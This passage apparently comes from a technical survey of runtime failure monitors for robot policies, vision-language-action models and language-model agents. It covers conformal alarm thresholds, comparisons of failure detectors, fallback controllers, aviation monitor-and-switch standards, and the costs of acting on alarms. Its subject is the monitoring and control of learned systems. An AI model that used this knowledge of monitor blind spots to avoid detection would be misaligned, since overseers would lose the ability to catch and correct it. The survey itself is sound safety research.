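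$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the chunks that put the hand in cell $c$. Variance would be misleading here. If half the chunks pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is large, although both plans are good. The entropy is only 1 bit if each half stays within one cell. If the chunks are spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits.

Both scores are summed over a sliding window, and the monitor raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds at the same step. This rule can't cause more false alarms than either score alone, so the limit $\alpha$ still holds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated and two physical tasks, sometimes with altered objects or start positions. They compared the band with a constant threshold based on the highest score in each run, and with a threshold set separately at each step to the mean plus a multiple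 of that step's standard deviation. The second of these has no guarantee for the whole run.

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The paper's main results use the threshold in the last row, which raised a false alarm in about a third of successful runs and has no proven limit on its false alarm rate. The false alarm rates of the two thresholds covered by the proof also exceeded their targets, which averaged 5.5%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the altered test conditions and suggest that separate training data and more calibration runs might help.

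Their balanced accuracy was 78%, well above the 69% of the score by Xu and colleagues, which detected only 55% of the failures in these tests. However, Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type using its results on the same five tasks, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

### Alarms from either of two scores

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, June 2026) combines two scores in the opposite way, raising an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. The monitor is for vision-language-action models and adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to the 77 to 136 milliseconds the model needs for each chunk of actions.

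The first score measures how far the network's activations just before its output lie from their average in the training data, using the same distance as Mallick and colleagues. The activations also depend on the random noise from which the policy starts, so Seligmann and colleagues always use the same noise when computing the score.

The second score measures how much the policy's plan changes from one chunk to the next. Consecutive chunks overlap in time, so both predict some of the same future steps. The score is the difference between their predictions of the hand's position, divided by the distance the hand is due to move during the overlap. A 4 cm difference gives a score of 0.2 if the hand is due to move 20 cm, and 0.8 if it is due to move only 5 cm. Good policies sometimes change their plans too, so the monitor limits the effect of any single change by adding a tenth of the new value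 to nine tenths of the previous score.

Each threshold was calibrated on 20 successful runs at a 5% level. The table shows results on real robots for $\pi_{0.5}$, a model with 3.6 billion parameters.

| Task | Failures detected by activations | Detected by changes of plan | Detected by either | False alarms with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3% | 82% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 61% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
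| Kitchen | 1% | 89% | 89% | 12% |
| Stacking | 53% | 35% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 24% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

Neither score works well on every task. The score based on activations is better at detecting a robot that keeps repeating a failed action, and the one based on changes of plan is better at detecting jerky, erratic motion. Both can miss a robot that stops too early or does not follow its instruction if its activations and plans still look normal.

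The false-alarm rates vary a lot between tasks, but their average is close to the limit implied by the calibration. With 20 calibration runs and a 5% level, the conformal rule sets each threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so a new successful run exceeds it with probability at most 1/21. The probability of exceeding at least one of two thresholds is then at most 2/21, or 9.5%. The average false-alarm rate over these five tasks and the same tasks with a smaller model, X-VLA, is 9.7%. Seligmann and colleagues drew the calibration runs at random from the successful test runs, so exchangeability was a reasonable assumption, but they claim no formal safety guarantee.

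Such small calibration sets also explain some of the missed failures, because one unusual successful run among the 20 is enough to raise the threshold above the scores of most failures. Detection also varied by policy. In a large simulated benchmark, the activation score detected every failure of X-VLA but only 20% to 44% of the failures of $\pi_{0.5}$.

### Runs of different lengths

A functional band compares step 60 of a new run with step 60 of the calibration runs, which makes sense only if the runs follow a similar schedule. Suppose the robot drops the towel and grasps it successfully at the second attempt. In the earlier example, the second grasp could produce a score of 6, which is normal for a grasp, but at a time when most runs have finished grasping and the threshold is back at 3.5, so the monitor would raise a false alarm. If the calibration data included enough such runs, the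 total rate of false alarms would stay below $\alpha$, but $q$ would be higher and the band less sensitive everywhere.

The late part of the band is also based on little data. If most successful runs end by step 100, only a few slow ones determine the mean curve after that, and there is no data beyond the longest run. Römer and colleagues mention padding the shorter runs as a possible remedy. Seligmann and colleagues use constant thresholds instead, because runs of their drawer task vary too much in length. A constant threshold based on the highest score in each run keeps the conformal guarantee without aligning the runs, but a long run still has more chances to exceed it than a short one.

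Scores that accumulate over a run grow with its length, and a failing robot often keeps trying until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that such scores detected failures mainly because the failed runs were long. In the nut-on-peg task of Xu and colleagues, STAC with its original constant threshold raised its alarms at step 352 on average, although a successful run took only 151 steps. With a functional band, the average fell to step 119. But the band made STAC less accurate when Xu and colleagues moved the camera during a task with a drinks can.

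A time limit can replace a failure score that raises its alarm late. If 99 successful runs all finished within 60 seconds, an alarm at 60 seconds has a false-alarm level of 1% for exchangeable runs, and it uses no camera images. A more complicated score is useful only if it detects failures before the time limit.

### Thresholds from familiar conditions

The guarantee no longer applies when conditions change, but the effect on the alarms depends on how the policy reacts. In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 cm mid-run, and bands calibrated under the original conditions still worked well. On the physical robot, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula next to it, or replaced the white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. Most scores then caused alarms in many successful runs, and in some tests nearly all successful runs had alarms.

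These successful runs were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that perhaps they should have counted as failures. Their remedy is to build a new band from successful runs in the new conditions. This restores the basis for the guarantee but takes time. The policy folded the crumpled towel in 58% of runs, so collecting 19 successes for group $B$ takes about 33 attempts.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested several detectors on new tasks more systematically. The paper's own detector is a small network that takes the policy's internal activations as input and is trained on both successful and failed runs. Gemini, a language model, was used to mark the point in each failed run's video when the decisive mistake became apparent. An alarm counts as early only if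 it comes at or before that point. The other papers measure detection time from the start of the run, so an alarm that looks early could still come after the mistake.

For each detector, Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures detected early across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of a run would score 20%. The table shows the results for simulated tasks where the training data left out an entire skill, such as pushing a button.

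| Detector | What it uses | Familiar tasks | Tasks with a new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Activations | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| SAFE (recurrent version) | Activations | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| STAC | Changes of plan | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| FailureSpot | Activations and plans | 30.4% | 19.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 71.2% | 15.9% |
| ActProbe | Plans and instruction | 20.3% | 13.6% |

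The distance-based score was the best on familiar tasks. On new skills it did worse than random alarms, and even the best detector lost over two fifths of its score. On a physical robot with one of eight tasks left out, the new detector scored 25.8% and SAFE 25.1%, a negligible difference given how much the results varied. Podolinsky and colleagues had to reimplement FailureSpot from its published description, so its result may not be representative.

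The advantage on new skills seems to come from the labels. SAFE treats every step of a failed run as an example of failure, including those after the mistake. A network trained this way can learn to recognise a bowl already on the floor, which doesn't help it predict the fall. Podolinsky and colleagues use only the steps up to the mistake. When they labelled all steps as SAFE does, their detector's score on new skills fell from 39.0% to 21.6%.

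Detectors that look for changes of plan tend to react late. In another simulated benchmark, Podolinsky and colleagues marked every failure two seconds later, so that slightly late alarms also counted. STAC's score on unseen tasks rose from 36.4% to 53.2%, while the new detector's rose only from 47.9% to 55.4%.

### Three ways to set the threshold

Podolinsky and colleagues also compared three calibration methods for their detector. Two use only successful runs. One of these sets a constant conformal threshold based on the highest score in each run, and the other uses a functional band. The third method, Learn then Test, also uses failed runs. It accepts a constant threshold only if the threshold passes two binomial tests, one for the false-alarm rate and one for the share of failures detected early. With 90% confidence, an accepted threshold meets both targets on new runs of the familiar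 tasks.

The tests are strict because the method tries many thresholds. It starts its search at 40 places, so each p-value must be at most $0.1/40=0.0025$. With 80 successful calibration runs and a false-alarm target of 20%, a threshold passes only if it causes an alarm in at most 6 of them (7.5%). If no threshold passes both tests, the method returns none.

The table shows results for a false-alarm target of 20%, over 14 splits of the tasks into familiar and unseen ones. For Learn then Test, the figures below the first row cover only the seven splits in which it returned a threshold.

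| | Learn then Test | Constant conformal | Functional band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions with a threshold | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| False alarms, familiar tasks | 10.4% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| False alarms, unseen tasks | 15.5% | 37.2% | 30.7% |
| Early detections, familiar tasks | 58.1% | 72.9% | 54.4% |
| Early detections, unseen tasks | 37.0% | 61.8% | 47.0% |
| Divisions within the 20% target, familiar tasks | 100% | 57% | 79% |
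| Divisions within the 20% target, unseen tasks | 71% | 21% | 21% |

Podolinsky and colleagues conclude that the conformal methods can give a false sense of safety, because they often miss the target even on familiar tasks. But conformal prediction guarantees the target only on average over datasets, and both averages on familiar tasks are below 20%. On unseen tasks the guarantee no longer applies, and the average false alarm rate for the constant threshold rose to nearly twice the target.

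Learn then Test did better on unseen tasks largely because its thresholds were higher. The constant conformal threshold with a target of 10% performed almost identically. Its false alarm rates were 9.3% on familiar tasks and 15.6% on unseen ones, and its early detection rates were 53.4% and 35.3%. An operator who expects new tasks could therefore get a similar safety margin by choosing a stricter target, although neither method guarantees that the margin will be large enough. For example, with a target of 40%, Learn then Test averaged 43.3% false alarms on unseen tasks.

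Learn then Test adds a limit on missed failures, but so far the limit is weak. With a false-alarm target of 20%, it certified only that the detector would catch at least 35% of failures early. Podolinsky and colleagues chose the 35% after seeing which targets passed, so the 90% confidence is only approximate. With a false-alarm target of 10%, they report no certified threshold in any of the 14 divisions.

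The two limits together also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct. If a share $\pi$ of all runs fail, at least $\beta$ of the failures cause an alarm, and at most $\alpha$ of the successful runs do, this share is at least

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

In the simulated tasks, about 58% of runs failed, and with $\beta=0.35$ and $\alpha=0.2$ the bound guarantees that at least 71% of alarms are correct. A policy good enough for a factory would fail much less often. If it failed in 5% of runs, the same limits would guarantee only 8%. If the average rates measured on familiar tasks replaced these limits, at least 23% of alarms would be correct, so up to 77% would interrupt a run that was going to succeed.

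## What to do when the alarm is raised

If most alarms interrupt runs that would have succeeded, a monitor's value depends on what happens after an alarm. The operator can stop the system, switch to a backup controller, ask a person for help, or retrain the controller.

Stopping works only if the system is safe when it stops. An aircraft taxiing on a runway can brake, but a drone in mid-air can't safely switch off. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that cutting a robot's power may make it drop its load or fall over.

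A backup controller has to work without the component that failed, and it needs enough time to act. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a monitor switches a two-legged robot from walking to balancing when it predicts a fall. Under the strongest pushes, the monitor produced a confident prediction an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be enough time for an automatic response to soften the fall, but not for a person to take over.

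Asking a person for help suits robots that can wait safely, such as one folding towels. Retraining can't help the current run and requires data about what went wrong. A safe response may leave the task unfinished, so *Physical AI* recommends evaluating autonomous and human-assisted results separately.

### Keeping a backup plan available

Suppose the drone can brake at 2 m/s² and has 2 m of free space ahead. If an alarm came the moment its camera failed, it could fly at up to 2.8 m/s and still stop in time. If the monitor takes half a second, the drone travels further before braking, and its highest safe speed $v$ follows from

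$$0.5v+\frac{v^2}{2\times2}=2 .$$

The solution is 2 m/s, but it would be 1.1 m/s with a delay of 1.5 seconds. A slow monitor therefore limits how fast the drone may fly even when nothing is wrong.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build this restriction into the controller. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. In their system, a neural network estimates position from camera images, and simpler sensors measure quantities such as speed. If the network fails, only the simpler sensors remain reliable, so the backup has to bring the system into a recovery set, a set of safe states where a simple controller can keep it using only those sensors. For a drone, the recovery set could be the states in which it has landed in an empty field.

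At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that meet three conditions:

1. Both plans start with the same command.
2. The fallback plan uses only the reliable sensors.
3. The fallback plan stays safe and reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every permitted disturbance and every position error up to a chosen limit.

After the shared first command, the rest of the fallback plan is still valid, and the system follows it if an alarm comes. If there is no alarm, the controller computes two new plans, which it can always do because it can extend the old fallback plan. Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if valid plans exist at the start and the position error stays within the limit until the alarm.

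In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road it was not allowed to land on. The controller kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. With another controller, which started looking for a landing site only after a failure, the drone came down on the road.

The proof requires an alarm as soon as the position error exceeds the limit. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold using past runs in which the error exceeded this limit, much as Feldman and colleagues used past failures. If there are $A$ such runs, the monitor misses a new case with probability at most $\delta+1/(A+1)$, where $\delta$ is a chosen risk. They tested this on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. The tests added rain, snow and darkness. With 100 calibration runs and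 the total risk limited to 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Without the fallback, which stops the aircraft, over 80% of the runs with an alarm would have failed. The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to slower monitors. A fast detector flags anything unusual, and a language model then has up to $K$ steps to decide whether the anomaly is dangerous and where to land. Meanwhile, the drone follows commands that keep every landing site within reach. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site the language model chose. The 2023 method, which does not account for this delay, succeeded in 23%, and a planner that started only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

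These simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for the decision. On the real drone's computer, queries to GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and queries to GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would fly 47 m in 18.9 seconds.

A backup plan can't make up for every delay in raising the alarm. If a betting test needs nine flights to detect a higher near-miss rate, no backup plan helps during those flights. The sensible response to such an alarm is to ground the drone and investigate.

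### Monitor, switch and backup in aviation

ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes a similar arrangement for aircraft. It calls the untrusted part, such as a learned autopilot, the "complex function". A trusted safety monitor observes this function or the aircraft's behaviour, and a trusted switch passes control to a recovery function when necessary.

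In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the design rules from a draft of this edition. The autopilot may operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect its errors and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The alarm threshold must leave the recovery function enough room to work. The monitor, switch and recovery function also need the level of assurance that the autopilot's task would normally require, so a low-assurance monitor can't protect a safety-critical function.

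A pilot can serve as a recovery function. In one example, an automatic backup acts first and the pilot is the second backup. Control may return to the autopilot after a recovery, but the designer has to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

### Measuring whether an alarm is worth acting on

After an intervention, nobody can observe how the run would have ended without it. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem in simulation by saving the complete state of the simulator and the robot policy every 8 or 10 steps of a normal run. It later restores each saved state and tries two alternatives several times. In one, the policy continues. In the other, a fixed recovery script makes the robot freeze, lower and release any object it may be holding, and pull back its arm before the policy resumes.

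The experiments included 1,562 runs of two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA-OFT, with 262 failures, and 128,340 restarts from saved states. Some versions of OpenVLA-OFT were weakened by adding random errors to their commands. A failed run counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate gives at least a 50% chance of success from one of its saved states.

| Policy | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
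|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened further | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The script more than doubled the number of recoverable runs in the first row but reduced it for both weakened versions. Another 32 runs in the first row were not recoverable with or without the script. Where the script could help, the last chance to use it typically came at step 64 of 220. In failing runs, a monitor that reacts when the robot's hand stops making progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

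Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then ask whether stopping and resetting the robot at an alarm lowers the cost of finishing the task. A reset costs 1, and the time for a typical successful run costs 0.1. Without a monitor, a failing run continues to step 220 and then needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only waiting time. A false alarm costs an unnecessary reset and another attempt. Acting on alarms saves money only if the false-alarm rate is below

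$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,s}{c},$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures detected, $s$ the saving from a correct alarm and $c$ the cost of a false one.

For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, 13.7% of runs failed, and the progress monitor detected 88% of the failures. A correct alarm saved 0.09 and a false one added 1.24, so it took about 14 correct alarms to offset one false alarm. The limit $f^*$ on the false-alarm rate is 1.0%. The monitor's threshold was meant to give 5% false alarms but gave 7.25%, which raised the average cost per completed task by 0.084, or 28%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would raise the average cost if its false-alarm rate exceeded 3.3%, so the 5% level common in conformal methods would be too high here.

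A good failure predictor can do even worse. A detector modelled on SAFE passed every test of detection and timing, but its false-alarm rate on new OpenVLA-OFT runs averaged 26.5% instead of the intended 5%. Acting on its alarms added about half a reset to the cost of each completed task. Across all the monitors, results on the usual measures were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed that acting on alarms cost less than ignoring them. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but there was still no clear benefit on the altered tasks. On the weakened policies, the SAFE-like detector lowered the cost in three of six tests. The largest saving, 0.043, was for a policy that failed in 34% of its runs.

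These results depend heavily on how serious a failure is. All 262 failures were simulated runs that ran out of time, and none damaged anything. If each failure that ran to the end also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm prevented that damage, the same calculation would allow the progress monitor up to 11% false alarms. Its actual 7.25% would then be acceptable.

### Interventions that ruin successful runs

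An intervention can also turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Intervention Paradox* for AI agents that answer questions or do simulated household tasks. A small language model, called the critic, predicts whether the agent will fail. Given a random failing example and a random successful one, it rates the failing one as more likely to fail 94% of the time. When the critic predicts failure, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or adds a warning.

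Let $r$ be the share of failures that the intervention rescues and $h$ the share of successes that it ruins. If the agent fails with probability $p$ without intervention, the success rate changes by $pr-(1-p)h$. This is positive only if

$$p>\frac{h}{r+h}.$$

On one set of questions, interventions cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to about 38%. Two other agents, Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7, gained nothing. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course to succeed. Better predictions would help only a little, because even intervening solely in runs that were going to fail would have raised the success rate by 4 to 8 percentage points.

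The household tasks were much harder, and interventions raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot on 50 tasks had predicted a benefit. Its estimates of $r=12\%$ and $h=56\%$ meant that interventions should help if more than 82% of runs fail, and 89% of the pilot runs did. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before any deployment. However, at an 11% success rate, the pilot had only about five successes per repetition, so its estimate of $h$ is rough.

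*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) reports a clearer benefit for a simulated robot arm, where a stronger policy takes over from a weaker one when a detector predicts failure. This rescued 10.1% of the runs that the weak policy would have failed. With the same limit on use of the stronger policy, switching without the detector rescued 4.6% and switching at random rescued 5.1%, so the timing of the alarms mattered. But the weak policy failed in 646 of 700 runs, which left few successes that switching could turn into failures, and the 10.1% doesn't account for any that it did.

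False alarms also do less harm when a restart involves no physical robot. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a method that restarts unpromising agent runs. The method reduced the text the agent processed by 15 to 20%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A second attempt can succeed by luck, so *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing responses to an alarm using the same number of attempts for each.

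### Turning violations into training data

If alarms keep recurring, the controller itself may need repair. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use the monitor to collect the training data. They start with a neural controller and a neural barrier function $B$, which should be positive in safe states and satisfy $\dot B+B\ge0$ along every trajectory. They can run the system but don't know its equations. The repair is a loop:

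1. Run the controller from random start states.
2. At every observed state, check whether the system is unsafe or violates a condition on $B$. The monitor estimates $\dot B$ from the change in $B$ between two observations.
3. Save every state with a violation.
4. Retrain the controller and $B$ together on these states, with a loss that penalises each violated condition.
5. Repeat until the monitor finds no more violations.

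A simpler monitor would save only unsafe states. Checking $B$ as well can reveal a problem while a different command could still keep the system safe.

They tested one round of repair on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The table shows averages over 50 new runs.

| Controller | Time spent in safe states | Time with $\dot B+B\ge0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 45.38% |
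| Repaired using unsafe states only | 96.61% | – |
| Repaired using all violations | 99.13% | 90.66% |

The full method used 548 new training states and the simpler one used 878, so the improvement did not come from more data. A second version of the monitor, which predicts violations in advance, gave similar results.

The safety rate is the share of time the drone was safe, not the share of runs. If the test runs lasted two minutes, like the monitored ones, the repaired drone was unsafe for about one second per run on average, compared with seven before the repair. That average could come from long violations in a few runs or a brief violation in every run. The repaired barrier function still violates its condition about 9% of the time, so it doesn't prove safety. Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee for the repaired controller and could in principle make it worse,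 although this never happened in their experiments.

### A new certificate for the new closed loop

Retraining changes the closed loop, so the old certificate no longer applies. If the monitor's threshold was calculated from the old controller's scores, it also has to be recalculated from new data. The runs that guided the repair can't be used to certify the retrained controller because they influenced its design, so certification needs new runs.

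If a team repairs and retests a controller until one version completes 59 clean flights, a controller that never improved can also pass by luck, just like the best of ten drones. The team can keep the total error probability across all rounds below 5% by allowing 2.5% in the first round and halving that allowance in each round after that. The first three rounds then require 72, 86 and 99 clean flights, and each later round requires 13 or 14 more than the one before.

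Adding a backup also changes the closed loop, even if the learned controller stays the same. A drone that slows down before a road visits different states from one that flies straight across. Sinha and colleagues therefore collected their calibration runs with the complete fallback controller in place, using the exact position from the simulator to trigger each fallback at the right moment. If the runs had come from a different controller, their bound would have needed an extra term for the distance between the two controllers' distributions of runs, and that distance is usually unknown.

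A certificate for the combined system should count unsafe runs and unfinished ones separately, because a drone that landed right after every take-off could have a low near-miss rate without completing any flights. Suppose that in 200 new flights the drone has 2 near misses and lands early 18 times because of an alarm. The binomial bound, at 95% confidence for each statement, gives a near-miss rate of at most 3.1% and a rate of unfinished or unsafe flights of at most 14.2%.

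Aviation's approach can avoid some of this retesting. ASTM intends its standard to allow upgrades of the complex function with minimal changes to the certification. This is reasonable if the monitor, switch and recovery function keep the aircraft safe whatever the complex function does. But if the monitor's reliability was measured on runs of one autopilot, an upgrade requires new runs. Even with a proof of safety for every autopilot, the operator would still have to measure how often the new one completes its flights.
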